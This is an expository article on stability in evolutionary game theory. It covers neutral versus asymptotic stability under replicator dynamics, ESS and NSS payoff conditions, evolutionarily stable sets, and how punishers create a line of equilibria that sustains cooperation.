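# Neutral and asymptotic stability in replicator dynamics, and what the difference means for cooperation

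## What does it mean for a population state to be stable?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through large populations when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. One of its central questions is which mixes of behaviour last. A population state is the share of the population that follows each strategy, and it can be stable in two senses. It is asymptotically stable if the population returns to it after any small disturbance. It is neutrally stable if the population stays close by but need not come back.

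In many models, cooperation survives because some individuals give up some of their own payoff to punish non-cooperators. Cooperation of this sort is often only neutrally stable. Once the non-cooperators have gone, there is nobody left to punish, so punishers earn the same as everyone else and selection does not restore their proportion if it shifts. How serious a weakness this is depends on what disturbs the population and how often.

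### Shares, payoffs and the replicator equation

Take a very large population in which each individual follows one of n strategies, and write xᵢ for the share that follows strategy i. The shares add up to 1. Individuals meet at random in pairs and play a game, in which an individual with strategy i who meets one with strategy j earns aᵢⱼ. The expected payoff of strategy i weights each possible payoff by the chance of the meeting:

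fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

The average payoff in the population is f̄ = x₁f₁ + … + xₙfₙ. The replicator equation then sets the rate at which each share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy that earns 0.1 more than average grows by about 10% per unit of time, and one that earns less than average shrinks. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, derives the equation in two ways, by assuming either that successful types leave more offspring or that individuals copy others who earn more. In both cases, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused because its share changes in proportion to its current size, so new strategies have to come from outside the equation.

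The replicator equation is still the most widely used equation in the field half a century after its introduction, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*. They also point out that it assumes the types differ in growth only through the game, which its users easily forget. If cooperators multiply faster than defectors for some unrelated reason, they can survive in a game where the equation predicts their extinction.

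### Two games of cooperation

With two strategies, cooperate and defect, a single number x describes the state: the share of cooperators. Since f̄ = x·f_C + (1−x)·f_D, the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1−x)(f_C − f_D)

so everything turns on which strategy earns more at the current x. Two standard games give different answers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. In the snowdrift game cooperation benefits both players, and two cooperators split the cost, like two drivers who shovel the same blocked road. The payoffs below follow Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, with b = 2 and c = 1 filled in.

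| Payoff to | meeting a cooperator | meeting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, Prisoner's Dilemma | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| Defector, Prisoner's Dilemma | b = 2 | 0 |
| Cooperator, snowdrift | b − c/2 = 1.5 | b − c = 1 |
| Defector, snowdrift | b = 2 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator whatever the population's mix, so the fraction of cooperators, x, follows dx/dt = −x(1−x). A population that starts with 99% cooperators has 40% after 5 units of time and less than half a percent after 10. The average payoff falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over that time.

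The snowdrift game ends in a mixture. Here f_C = 1 + 0.5x and f_D = 2x, which gives

dx/dt = x(1−x)(1 − 1.5x)

The two payoffs are equal at x = 2/3, in agreement with the general formula 1 − c/(2b−c). Now disturb the population. If the share of cooperators drops to 0.6, cooperators earn 1.3 and defectors 1.2, so cooperators increase. If it rises to 0.8, cooperators earn 1.4 and defectors 1.6, so cooperators decrease. The population moves back towards two thirds from both sides, and from 0.60 it takes about 6.7 units of time to reach 0.66. (The mixture is no triumph for cooperation. Everyone earns 1.33 there, against 1.5 if all cooperated.)

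### Staying near and coming back

A rest point is a population state that the dynamics leave unchanged, so dxᵢ/dt = 0 for every strategy i. It may not survive even a small change in the population. A population made up only of cooperators is a rest point even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has no defectors to multiply. But if just 1% of the population becomes defectors, they spread and replace the cooperators.

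Stability describes how the population state behaves near a rest point. Here x* is the rest point, x(t) is the state at time t, and |x(t) − x*| is the distance between them. The definitions below are the usual ones, as in Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*.

- The rest point is **Lyapunov stable** if every path that starts close enough stays close. In symbols: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.
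- It is **asymptotically stable** if it is Lyapunov stable and, in addition, there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0) − x*| < δ implies x(t) → x* as t → ∞.

A neutrally stable state is a rest point that is stable but not asymptotically stable. After a small disturbance, the population stays near that state but does not necessarily return to it. Similarly, a ball nudged on a flat table comes to rest a little way from where it was, whereas a ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back.

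Asymptotic stability requires Lyapunov stability as well as convergence because a path that starts nearby can make a long detour before it converges, as LibreTexts' *Ordinary Differential Equations* explains. For example, a point that moves round a circle with speed 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle, always ends up at θ = 0, but if it starts just past 0 it has to travel almost the whole circle to get there. Similarly, a population whose cooperators nearly die out before recovering is not stable in any useful sense.

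The basin of attraction of x* is the set of starting states from which the population converges to x*. For the snowdrift mixture, the basin contains every state with both strategies present. Other asymptotically stable states can have much smaller basins, because the definition only requires recovery from small disturbances and doesn't specify how small. Suppose that hunting hare yields a payoff of 3 for certain, while hunting stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. If s is the share of stag hunters, their average payoff is 4s, so their share grows only when s is above 0.75. The all-stag state is asymptotically stable, but if a disturbance converts 30% of the population to hare hunting, s falls to 0.7 and the population moves to all-hare.

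Neutral stability takes two forms. In the first, the rest points form a continuous line. If two strategies always earn the same payoff, then dx/dt = 0 at every x, so any mixture of them stays as it is. This is the situation of punishers and other cooperators once defectors have disappeared, although Hofbauer and Sigmund, who mention the case for two strategies, set it aside as trivial. In the second form, the population follows a closed loop. Suppose the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors are w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a tie. When w = l, a population that starts near equal shares of the three strategies keeps circling that point without spiralling in or out.

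### The linear test

Checking the definitions directly means following every nearby path, which is rarely practical. The usual shortcut is to approximate the equation near the rest point with a linear one. With one variable and dx/dt = g(x), a small deviation u = x − x* obeys approximately du/dt = g′(x*)·u, so it changes like e^(λt) with λ = g′(x*). For the snowdrift mixture, λ = −1/3, so a deviation should shrink to a tenth of its size in about 6.9 units of time, close to the 6.7 from the exact calculation.

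With several strategies, the single derivative becomes a table of derivatives, the Jacobian matrix J, whose entry in row i and column j measures how the growth of share i responds to a small change in share j. Because the shares add up to 1, n − 1 variables suffice for n strategies. A deviation u then follows du/dt = Ju. Whether it grows or decays depends on the eigenvalues of J, the numbers λ for which some direction v satisfies Jv = λv. A deviation along v changes in proportion to e^(λt). If λ is complex, its imaginary part produces rotation, and its real part alone determines whether the deviation grows or decays.

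If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the rest point is asymptotically stable. If at least one has a positive real part, it is unstable. A rest point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has zero real part. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Venturi sets out in *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems*, a continuous and reversible map turns the true paths near a hyperbolic point into those of the linear equation, so the linear equation is a reliable guide to behavior there.

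Some eigenvalues of the replicator equation can be found without calculus. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that if strategy i is absent at a rest point, then fᵢ − f̄ is an eigenvalue there. It is the strategy's growth rate when the first few individuals introduce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector among cooperators earns 2 while the average is 1, so λ = 1 and the all-cooperator state is unstable. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while the average is 0, so λ = −1 and the all-defector state is asymptotically stable. If an absent strategy would earn exactly the average, λ = 0 and the rest point is non-hyperbolic.

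A zero real part doesn't determine whether the rest point is stable, because stability then depends on the terms that the linear approximation omits. Let x be any quantity that can be slightly above or below 0, and compare three equations that each have a rest point at x = 0 with eigenvalue 0.

| Equation | Path from x(0) = 0.1 | Rest point at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x³ | 0.1/√(1 + 0.02t), which tends to 0 | asymptotically stable |
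| dx/dt = x³ | 0.1/√(1 − 0.02t), which goes to infinity by t = 50 | unstable |
| dx/dt = 0 | stays at 0.1 | neutrally stable |

The rest point of dx/dt = −x² attracts from above and repels from below. If x is a share, it cannot be negative, so only the attraction from above matters. When one eigenvalue is zero, the system can be unstable even if the remaining eigenvalues are negative. Venturi works through two systems with two variables each, both with eigenvalues 0 and −1, and finds that one is stable and the other unstable.

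A state is asymptotically stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, but this condition is not necessary. In dx/dt = −x³, for example, the state x = 0 is asymptotically stable even though its eigenvalue is zero. A zero eigenvalue therefore does not prove that a cooperative state is merely neutral. Some sources, including Armao's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment* (2009), overstate the test by saying that all eigenvalues of an asymptotically stable state must have negative real parts.

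Under dx/dt = −x³, the zero eigenvalue at x = 0 makes the return to equilibrium slow. A deviation of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve and another 600 to halve again, and it reaches a tenth of its original size only after 4,950. In the snowdrift population, a deviation shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 7 units.

### Two uses of "neutral stability"

The literature uses "neutral stability" in two senses. The first is the property of a rest point defined above, which depends on the paths that the dynamics produce. The second is a condition on payoffs. A neutrally stable strategy (NSS) is one that earns at least as much as any rare mutant strategy once the mutant has appeared, and an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that earns strictly more. Both conditions are defined without reference to time, paths or an equation of motion.

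*Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2017) distinguishes static from dynamic stability. Static stability depends only on the incentives to change strategy. Dynamic stability also depends on a law of motion, such as the replicator equation, so the same game can have different dynamic properties under different laws. In rock-paper-scissors with w = l, equal shares happen to be neutrally stable in both senses, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. It is safest to specify whether "neutrally stable" refers to a state, where it describes the population's paths, or to a strategy, where it describes payoffs.

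### Disturbing the state, the payoffs or the process

Both definitions of stability consider only a single shift in the population shares, after which the same equation runs undisturbed. Real populations also undergo changes in the game and in how strategies spread, and a state can be robust to one of these disturbances but not to another.

When payoffs change slightly, a hyperbolic rest point generally moves a little and keeps its stability. For example, if the cost of cooperation in the snowdrift game rises from 1 to 1.1, the rest point moves from 0.67 to 0.62 and remains asymptotically stable. Neutral stability generally does not survive such changes. In rock-paper-scissors, the eigenvalues at equal shares have real part (l − w)/6, where w is the gain from a win and l is the loss from a defeat. If w is slightly larger than l, the loops become inward spirals and the rest point becomes asymptotically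 stable. If w is slightly smaller, the spirals run outward until at nearly every moment one strategy or another is close to extinction. A small change can also eliminate a line of rest points. If one of two equally successful strategies gains an advantage of 0.01, it grows from half of the population to 99% in about 460 units of time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Stability for Non-linear Systems* describes such borderline cases as sensitive to the exact values of the coefficients. Neutral stability therefore usually depends on an exact equality of payoffs, and it is fair to ask of any model whether there is a reason for that equality.

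The process can change as well. One such change is mutation: a steady inflow of strategies that does not depend on payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund add a constant inflow of this kind to the replicator equation. With a total rate m, divided equally among the strategies, it becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + m(1/n − xᵢ)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with mutation rate m = 0.02, the all-defector state shifts to one with 1% cooperators, and halving m halves that share, because selection keeps the population close to all defectors. When two strategies always earn the same, only mutation changes their shares. The share x of one strategy then follows dx/dt = m(1/2 − x), so the population ends at half and half for every positive m, though it takes longer to get there when m is smaller. On a line of rest points, then, even rare mutation determines the long-run mix, and the payoffs along the line have no effect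 on it.

In a finite population, the strategies' shares also move in random steps, and the replicator equation describes only their expected motion. Sandholm notes that this approximation is very good for large populations over limited spans of time. Selection keeps correcting the random steps near the snowdrift mixture, but they can accumulate along a line of rest points, which is called random drift. Whether they accumulate depends on how strategies spread, which the replicator equation leaves out. If individuals die and others reproduce in proportion to payoff, the shares of two equally successful strategies wander. If individuals switch only when they meet someone who earns more, the shares stay put because nobody switches between equally successful strategies.

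Armao argues that true evolutionary stability requires asymptotic stability, because uncorrected mutations can move a population from a merely stable state to a neighbouring unstable one. This danger is real, but asymptotic stability may not protect a population from repeated disturbances, since it only guarantees a return after one small disturbance, given unlimited time. If a population needs 4,950 units of time to undo most of a disturbance and suffers a new one every 100 units, it may never return.

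## Can payoffs alone show which kind of stability a strategy has?

Often they can, because certain payoff comparisons guarantee that a population state is Lyapunov stable or asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, without the need to follow paths or calculate eigenvalues. Huttegger and Zollman describe the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as a shortcut of this kind, and biologists were using it before anyone had written down the dynamics. But a state can fail the ESS test, and even the weaker test for a neutrally stable strategy (NSS), and still attract every nearby path.

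### The payoff conditions

Write u(q, x) = q₁f₁ + … + qₙfₙ for the payoff of someone who plays strategy i with probability qᵢ in a population with shares x. The population's average payoff f̄ is then u(x, x). Suppose that the residents all play x* and that a small share ε of mutants appears who play q. The residents' payoff minus the mutants' payoff is

(1 − ε)[u(x*, x*) − u(q, x*)] + ε[u(x*, q) − u(q, q)]

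When ε is small, payoffs against residents determine the sign unless residents and mutants do equally well against residents. In that case, payoffs against mutants determine it. Each condition below must hold for every mutant q other than x*.

| Condition on x* | Against residents | If that is a tie, against mutants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Nash equilibrium | u(x*, x*) > u(q, x*) | no ties occur | all-stag in the stag hunt |
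| ESS | u(x*, x*) ≥ u(q, x*) | u(x*, q) > u(q, q) | the snowdrift mixture |
| NSS | u(x*, x*) ≥ u(q, x*) | u(x*, q) ≥ u(q, q) | equal shares in rock-paper-scissors with w = l |

To be a Nash equilibrium, a strategy only has to do at least as well against residents as any mutant does. In the snowdrift game, every strategy earns 4/3 against the mixture of two thirds cooperation and one third defection, so every mutant ties with the mixture. Against a mutant that cooperates with probability a, the mixture earns 1.5(2/3 − a)² more than the mutant earns against itself. This difference is positive unless a = 2/3, so the mixture is an ESS.

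How rare the mutants have to be depends on the game. All-stag resists hare hunters as long as they make up less than 25% of the population, a limit called the invasion barrier. Weibull's textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) explains that an ESS in a pairwise game with finitely many strategies has one invasion barrier that holds against every mutant strategy. The proof below uses this fact.

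### The proof by relative entropy

The same list of numbers x* can stand for a mixed strategy or for the state of a population in which a share x*ᵢ plays pure strategy i. In pairwise games, the state x* is asymptotically stable if the strategy x* is an ESS, and Lyapunov stable if the strategy x* is an NSS.

Both follow from one function, the relative entropy, which measures how far the current shares x are from x*:

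H(x) = Σ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ)

The sum runs over the strategies that x* uses. Since ln a ≤ a − 1, with equality only at a = 1, setting a = xᵢ/x*ᵢ gives −H ≤ Σ(xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ≤ 0. So H is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. Under the replicator equation it changes at the rate

dH/dt = −Σ x*ᵢ(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = −Σ x*ᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = −[u(x*, x) − u(x, x)]

H falls at a rate equal to the resident strategy's payoff advantage over the current population. In the snowdrift game with 60% cooperators, for example, H is 0.0095. The resident mixture x* would earn 1.2667 against this population, whose average payoff is 1.26, so H falls at a rate of 0.0067.

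An ESS has such an advantage at every nearby state. Any state near x* has the form x = (1 − ε)x* + εq with ε small, and its average payoff is (1 − ε)u(x*, x) + εu(q, x). When ε is below the invasion barrier, u(x*, x) is larger than u(q, x) and therefore larger than the average. The same barrier holds for all mutants, so this is true throughout a neighbourhood of x*, and H keeps falling until the population reaches x*. For an NSS the inequalities are weak, so H may stay constant but cannot rise, and a path that starts close to x* stays close.

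Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave the first proof for an ESS. They used eigenvalues and had to assume that any strategy missing from the ESS would earn strictly less than the residents. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, removed this assumption by following a product of powers of the shares, whose logarithm is −H plus a constant. Weibull credits the result for an NSS to Thomas in 1985 and to Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*

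The linear test gives no answer when Taylor and Jonker's assumption does not hold. Suppose each player earns 1 from every meeting, except that two mutants who meet each earn 0. Mutants earn as much as residents when they meet a resident but less when they meet a mutant, so the resident strategy is an ESS. The mutants' share ε follows dε/dt = −ε²(1 − ε), so the all-resident state is asymptotically stable even though its eigenvalue is zero.

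The theorems also require continuous time. Taylor and Jonker considered rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and slightly less than 0 for a tie, which makes equal shares of the three strategies an ESS. If the payoff for a tie is −0.1, a small deviation shrinks by about 3% per unit of time under the replicator equation. With the same payoffs, the deviation grows by about 14% per generation if the whole population reproduces at once in separate generations, because each step overshoots.

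### A stable mixture that fails the test

Consider a game with three strategies and the following payoffs to the row strategy.

| | meeting 1 | meeting 2 | meeting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

At equal shares all three strategies earn 2/3, so the even mixture is a rest point. It is asymptotically stable because its eigenvalues, (−1 ± i√2)/3, have negative real parts. Nearby paths spiral inwards, and each turn takes about 13 units of time and removes about 99% of the deviation. Yet the mixture is neither an ESS nor an NSS, because it earns (0 − 3 − 1)/3 = −4/3 against strategy 1, while strategy 1 earns 0 against itself.

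Authors usually credit this game to Zeeman, whose *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980) includes it with these eigenvalues, but Taylor and Jonker had published a counterexample of the same kind two years earlier. Zeeman explains that an influx of strategy 1 has a slight advantage at first, but its spread helps strategy 3, which soon wipes out that advantage, and strategy 2 then displaces strategy 3. H rises during part of each turn and falls by more during the rest.

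The ESS test misses this because it treats the mutants as a group with a fixed composition and compares the group's average payoff with the residents'. In Taylor and Jonker's example, the successful mutant group consists of two pure types with unequal payoffs. The type with the higher payoff multiplies faster, so the group loses the composition that gave it its advantage. The group could keep that composition only if the better type transferred part of its gains to the other.

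Stability can therefore depend on whether individuals mix strategies themselves or the population contains a mix of individuals who each play one strategy. Suppose that in Zeeman's game every resident randomises evenly among the three strategies, instead of a third of the population playing each. The residents' mix is then fixed, and the share ε of mutants who play strategy 1 grows at the rate (4/3)ε²(1 − ε). Starting from 1%, the mutants reach half of the population after about 77 units of time. Weibull reports that, in general, a strategy is an ESS exactly when its state is asymptotically stable whichever finite set of pure and mixed strategies the population's members play, apart from differences that do not affect behaviour.

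Zeeman's even mixture does not attract every state in which all strategies are present, because a population that plays only strategy 1 is also asymptotically stable. An ESS that uses every strategy does attract all of those states, but a stable state need not be an ESS to do so. Weibull gives a game in which a mixture that is not even an NSS attracts them all.

An NSS that is not an ESS can still be asymptotically stable. Taylor and Jonker's game has the payoff rows (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3). If d₁ and d₂ are the deviations of the first two shares from the rest point, the resident mixture's payoff advantage over the population is (d₁ − d₂)² − αd₂². The mixture is therefore an ESS only when α is negative, but Taylor and Jonker find it dynamically stable for every α below 3. At α = 0 it is an NSS but not an ESS, because the advantage is zero along the line d₁ = d₂. Paths cross that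 line without stopping on it, so H keeps falling afterwards and the population returns to the rest point.

Payoffs are also enough in some other cases. With only two strategies, a state is asymptotically stable exactly when it is an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the same holds with any number of strategies if both players in a meeting always receive the same payoff. They also note that a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium is never Lyapunov stable. If a Nash equilibrium is not an NSS, one has to examine the paths.

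### Lines of rest points

The simplest source of neutrality is a line of rest points between strategies that earn the same payoff. *Evolutionary Dynamics and a Refinement of the Neutral Stability Criterion* (Torstensson, 2005) shows how this works in a game with a third strategy.

| | meeting 1 | meeting 2 | meeting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

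Strategies 1 and 2 earn different payoffs only against strategy 3. Without strategy 3, both earn 2, so every mixture of them is a rest point. Each of these mixtures is also an NSS. If the population is split evenly between the two and players of strategy 3 then replace 10% of everyone, the newcomers die out, but strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 while they last. The population ends at about 51.4% strategy 1 and 48.6% strategy 2, and nothing moves it back to an even split. Cooperators and punishers are in a similar position, since their payoffs differ only when defectors are present.

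### Closed orbits

A rest point can also be neutrally stable with no other rest point nearby. In rock-paper-scissors with w = l, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average payoff is zero at every state. Equal shares also earn zero against every population, so the payoff advantage in the entropy formula is always zero and H never changes. For equal shares, constant H means the product x₁x₂x₃ is constant, and each value of this product between 0 and 1/27 corresponds to one closed loop. A population that starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors follows a loop on which every share varies between about 19% and 50%. A further disturbance moves it to another loop, where it remains.

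In this case the eigenvalues are imaginary rather than zero. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, attribute closed orbits to symmetries that give the replicator equation a constant of motion, a quantity that stays the same along each path. In rock-paper-scissors, that quantity is H.

Cooperation can also circulate in this way. In a public goods game, group members can contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among the whole group. *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Huhh, 2019) describes a voluntary version, studied earlier by Hauert and colleagues, in which people can also stay out and receive a fixed payoff σ. In the example here, groups have N = 5 members, a contribution is 1, r = 3 and σ = 1, and a lone participant also receives σ.

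When everyone takes part, a contributed unit returns only 3/5 to the person who gave it, so defectors do better than cooperators. As defectors spread, the payoff from taking part falls below the payoff from staying out, so people withdraw and groups shrink. In a group of two, a contributed unit returns 3/2 to its giver, so cooperators do better than defectors. As cooperators spread, taking part becomes attractive again. The cycle requires r to be above 2, because otherwise contributors get back no more than they gave, even in a pair.

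Let v be the share who stay out and g the fraction of cooperators among those who take part. Averaging over the groups that form at random gives

dg/dt = −g(1 − g)F(v)

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(1 − vᴺ⁻¹)(σ − (r − 1)g)

Here F(v) is the average advantage of defecting over cooperating, which depends only on how many people take part. Both right-hand sides split into a factor that contains only g and a factor that contains only v. The quantity

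σ ln g + (r − 1 − σ) ln(1 − g) + ∫ F(v)/[v(1 − v)(1 − vᴺ⁻¹)] dv

therefore stays constant, as one can check by differentiating it. It has a peak at the rest point, so the paths around that point are closed loops. With the numbers above, the rest point has 46% staying out, 27% cooperating and 27% defecting, and small loops take about 18 units of time.

On average, people earn no more from this cooperation than they would by staying out. The share who stay out grows at the rate σ − f̄, where σ = 1 is the payoff for staying out and f̄ is the population's average payoff. This share returns to its starting value after each loop, so f̄ must average 1 over the loop. It would be 2 if everyone cooperated. Huhh also reports that the average payoff does not exceed the payoff for staying out.

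### When more than two interact

The two theorems do not cover the voluntary game. The number of participants determines how many ways the pool is split, so payoffs are not linear in the shares. Bomze and Weibull show that the theorems can fail in such games, giving an example in which even an ESS is not Lyapunov stable.

The trouble comes from the invasion barrier. When payoffs are not linear, each mutant may face a barrier of its own, and these barriers may become arbitrarily small. Suppose that residents have the share s₀ and two types of mutant have the shares s₁ and s₂. Let the payoffs be 0, φ and 2φ, where

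φ = s₁⁴ − 2(s₀s₂ − s₁²)²

Payoffs of this form can arise in groups of five, since each player then has four randomly chosen partners. The resident strategy is an ESS because any mutant group with a fixed composition loses once it is rare enough. If the group contains only the first type, φ = −s₁⁴. If it contains any of the second type, the term −2(s₀s₂)² outweighs the rest when the group is sufficiently rare. But a group with 99% of the first type and 1% of the second loses only while it makes up less than about 0.6% of the population, and with 0.1% of the second type the limit is about 0.06%.

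Both mutants therefore earn more than the residents at some states arbitrarily close to the all-resident state, namely those where s₀s₂ = s₁². The growth rates keep the ratio s₀s₂/s₁² constant, so a population that starts on this curve stays on it. It moves away from the all-resident state, extremely slowly at first, until the second type of mutant has taken over.

Bomze and Weibull propose stronger conditions for games of this kind. Torstensson explains that a strategy is uninvadable if it is an ESS with a single barrier that holds against all mutants, and unbeatable if it is an NSS with such a barrier. Bomze and Weibull show that a strong form of uninvadability implies asymptotic stability and that a strong form of unbeatability implies Lyapunov stability. The entropy calculation does not use linearity, but it does require the resident strategy to out-earn the population at every state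 in some neighbourhood. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a strategy with this property a local ESS, and it remains asymptotically stable when payoffs are not linear.

A standard public goods game avoids the problem even though people play it in groups. If everyone takes part, a player has on average (N − 1)x cooperating partners. A defector's expected payoff is then r(N − 1)x/N, and a cooperator's is r(N − 1)x/N + r/N − 1. Both are linear in x, as if the player met each partner separately, so the pairwise theorems apply. They still apply if each punisher fines each defector a fixed amount, because the fines also add up partner by partner.

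### Evolutionarily stable sets

On a line of rest points, no single state can be asymptotically stable, but the line as a whole may attract its surroundings. Thomas introduced a payoff condition for this in 1985. An evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, is a non-empty closed set X of strategies such that each x* in X has a neighbourhood in which

u(x*, x) ≥ u(x, x), with strict inequality whenever x is outside X.

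Every member of an ES set is an NSS, and if the set has only one member, that member is an ESS. The set as a whole is asymptotically stable, so paths that start near it stay near it and converge to it. After a disturbance, however, the population may converge to a different member of the set from the one it left.

In Torstensson's game, the mixtures of strategies 1 and 2 form an ES set. If z is the share of strategy 3, a mixture x* has a payoff advantage of z(2 − 3z + x*₁ − x₁) over the population x. Close to x*, this advantage is positive when z > 0 and zero when z = 0. Any invasion by a few players of strategy 3 therefore fails, even though it shifts the proportions of strategies 1 and 2.

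Rock-paper-scissors with w = l has no ES set. Equal shares tie with every population, so an ES set that contained them would also have to contain all nearby populations, none of which is a Nash equilibrium. ES sets therefore help with lines of rest points but not with closed orbits. In an indirect invasion, a mutant that earns the same as the residents spreads by chance and lets in another that earns more. *Robustness against indirect invasions* proves that a strategy withstands this exactly when it belongs to a minimal ES set.

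As with single states, the payoff condition is sufficient but not necessary. Weibull describes a line of rest points that attracts all nearby paths although none of its members is an NSS, and notes that Thomas mistook it for an ES set. A line also fails the condition if only part of it consists of NSSs. The last NSS ties with its neighbours further along the line, so an ES set would have to include them, but they are not NSSs.

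## Why do punishers create a line of equilibria?

Once defectors are gone, punishers earn the same as other cooperators, so every mix of the two is a rest point. The smallest game with this property has three strategies, and a little algebra is enough to work out where every starting population ends up.

### The punisher game

*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) analyses a game with punishers that goes back to simulations by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson. Cooperators and defectors play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with benefit b and cost c. Punishers also cooperate, but when they meet a defector, they pay k to impose a fine p. The standard values are b = 2, c = 1, p = 2.5 and k = 0.2.

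| Payoff to | meeting a cooperator | meeting a defector | meeting a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 | b − c = 1 |
| Defector | b = 2 | 0 | b − p = −0.5 |
| Punisher | b − c = 1 | −c − k = −1.2 | b − c = 1 |

The rows for cooperators and punishers differ only in the middle column. If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers, the expected payoffs are

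f_C = b(1 − y) − c

f_D = b(1 − y) − pz

f_P = b(1 − y) − c − ky

Here are the payoffs in three populations:

| Cooperators / defectors / punishers | f_C | f_D | f_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 0% / 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% / 0% / 30% | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The first two populations contain no defectors, so f_D is the payoff that the first defector to enter would earn. That defector would do badly in the first population and well in the second, although cooperators and punishers earn 1 in both.

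The term b(1 − y) appears in all three payoffs, so the benefit of cooperation has no effect on which strategy spreads. If b were 0.5, the shares would follow the same paths as before, and with enough punishers, the fine could hold the population in a state where everyone contributes and loses 0.5.

The average payoff is f̄ = (b − c)(1 − y) − (p + k)yz. Subtracting it from f_C and f_P gives the replicator equations

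dx/dt = xy[(p + k)z − c]

dz/dt = zy[(p + k)z − c − k]

and the share of defectors changes by whatever keeps the total at 1. Both right-hand sides contain the factor y. When y = 0, nothing changes, whatever x and z are. The states without defectors form one side of the triangle of possible populations, the cooperator–punisher edge, and all of them are rest points.

### The two eigenvalues on the edge

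Take a state on the edge with a share x of cooperators and 1 − x of punishers. Two variables describe the population, and x and y are the convenient pair. The Jacobian matrix there is

| | effect of a change in x | effect of a change in y |
|---|---|---|
| on dx/dt | 0 | x[(p + k)(1 − x) − c] |
| on dy/dt | 0 | c − p(1 − x) |

The first column is zero because a shift along the edge leads to another rest point. The entry below the diagonal is therefore zero, so the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries:

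λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = c − p(1 − x)

The first belongs to the direction along the edge, and the second is the growth rate of the first few defectors. A defector saves the cost c and expects to pay the fine p in a fraction 1 − x of meetings, so defecting loses when

z = 1 − x > c/p

The punisher threshold is c/p, which is 1/2.5, or 40%, with the standard values. If 60% of the population are punishers, λ₂ = −0.5, and an invasion of 1% defectors shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 4.6 units of time. If 30% are punishers, λ₂ = 0.25, and the defectors double every 2.8 units while they are rare.

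Cooney correctly classifies the states above the threshold as neutrally stable, although the linear test cannot establish this because one eigenvalue is zero. The threshold can also be too high for any population to reach. In a second case that Cooney plots, the fine is only 0.5, half the cost of cooperating, so c/p = 2 and even a population made up entirely of punishers cannot keep defectors out.

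### Where every population ends up

At the corner of the triangle opposite this edge, everyone defects and earns 0. A lone cooperator there earns −1 and a lone punisher −1.2, so the eigenvalues are −c and −(c + k), both negative. The all-defector state is therefore asymptotically stable for every positive cost of cooperating, however large the fine. Sasaki and Uchida (2013) explain in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* that heavier fines do not help because almost none of the defectors meet the rare punisher, who loses payoff by punishing nearly everyone.

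Along the side between cooperators and defectors there is nobody to punish, and the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the defectors win.

The side between defectors and punishers has a rest point in its interior. With x = 0 and y = 1 − z, the payoffs become

f_P = bz − c − k(1 − z)

f_D = bz − pz

and the difference is f_P − f_D = (p + k)z − (c + k). It is zero at

z = (c + k)/(p + k) = 1.2/2.7 ≈ 0.44

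Punishers earn more than defectors and increase above this share, and they decrease below it. The eigenvalue along this side is (c + k)(p − c)/(p + k) ≈ 0.67. Cooperators are absent at the rest point, and the other eigenvalue is their growth rate when a few are introduced, k(p − c)/(p + k) ≈ 0.11. Both eigenvalues are positive, so the rest point repels the population in every direction.

Cooney prints a different location, y = 1 − c/p, which is correct only if punishing costs nothing. It would mean 40% punishers and 60% defectors, but at that mix the punishers earn −0.32 and the defectors −0.2, so the population is not at equilibrium. The payoffs Cooney gives later, for a game with only these two strategies, also lead to 44% punishers.

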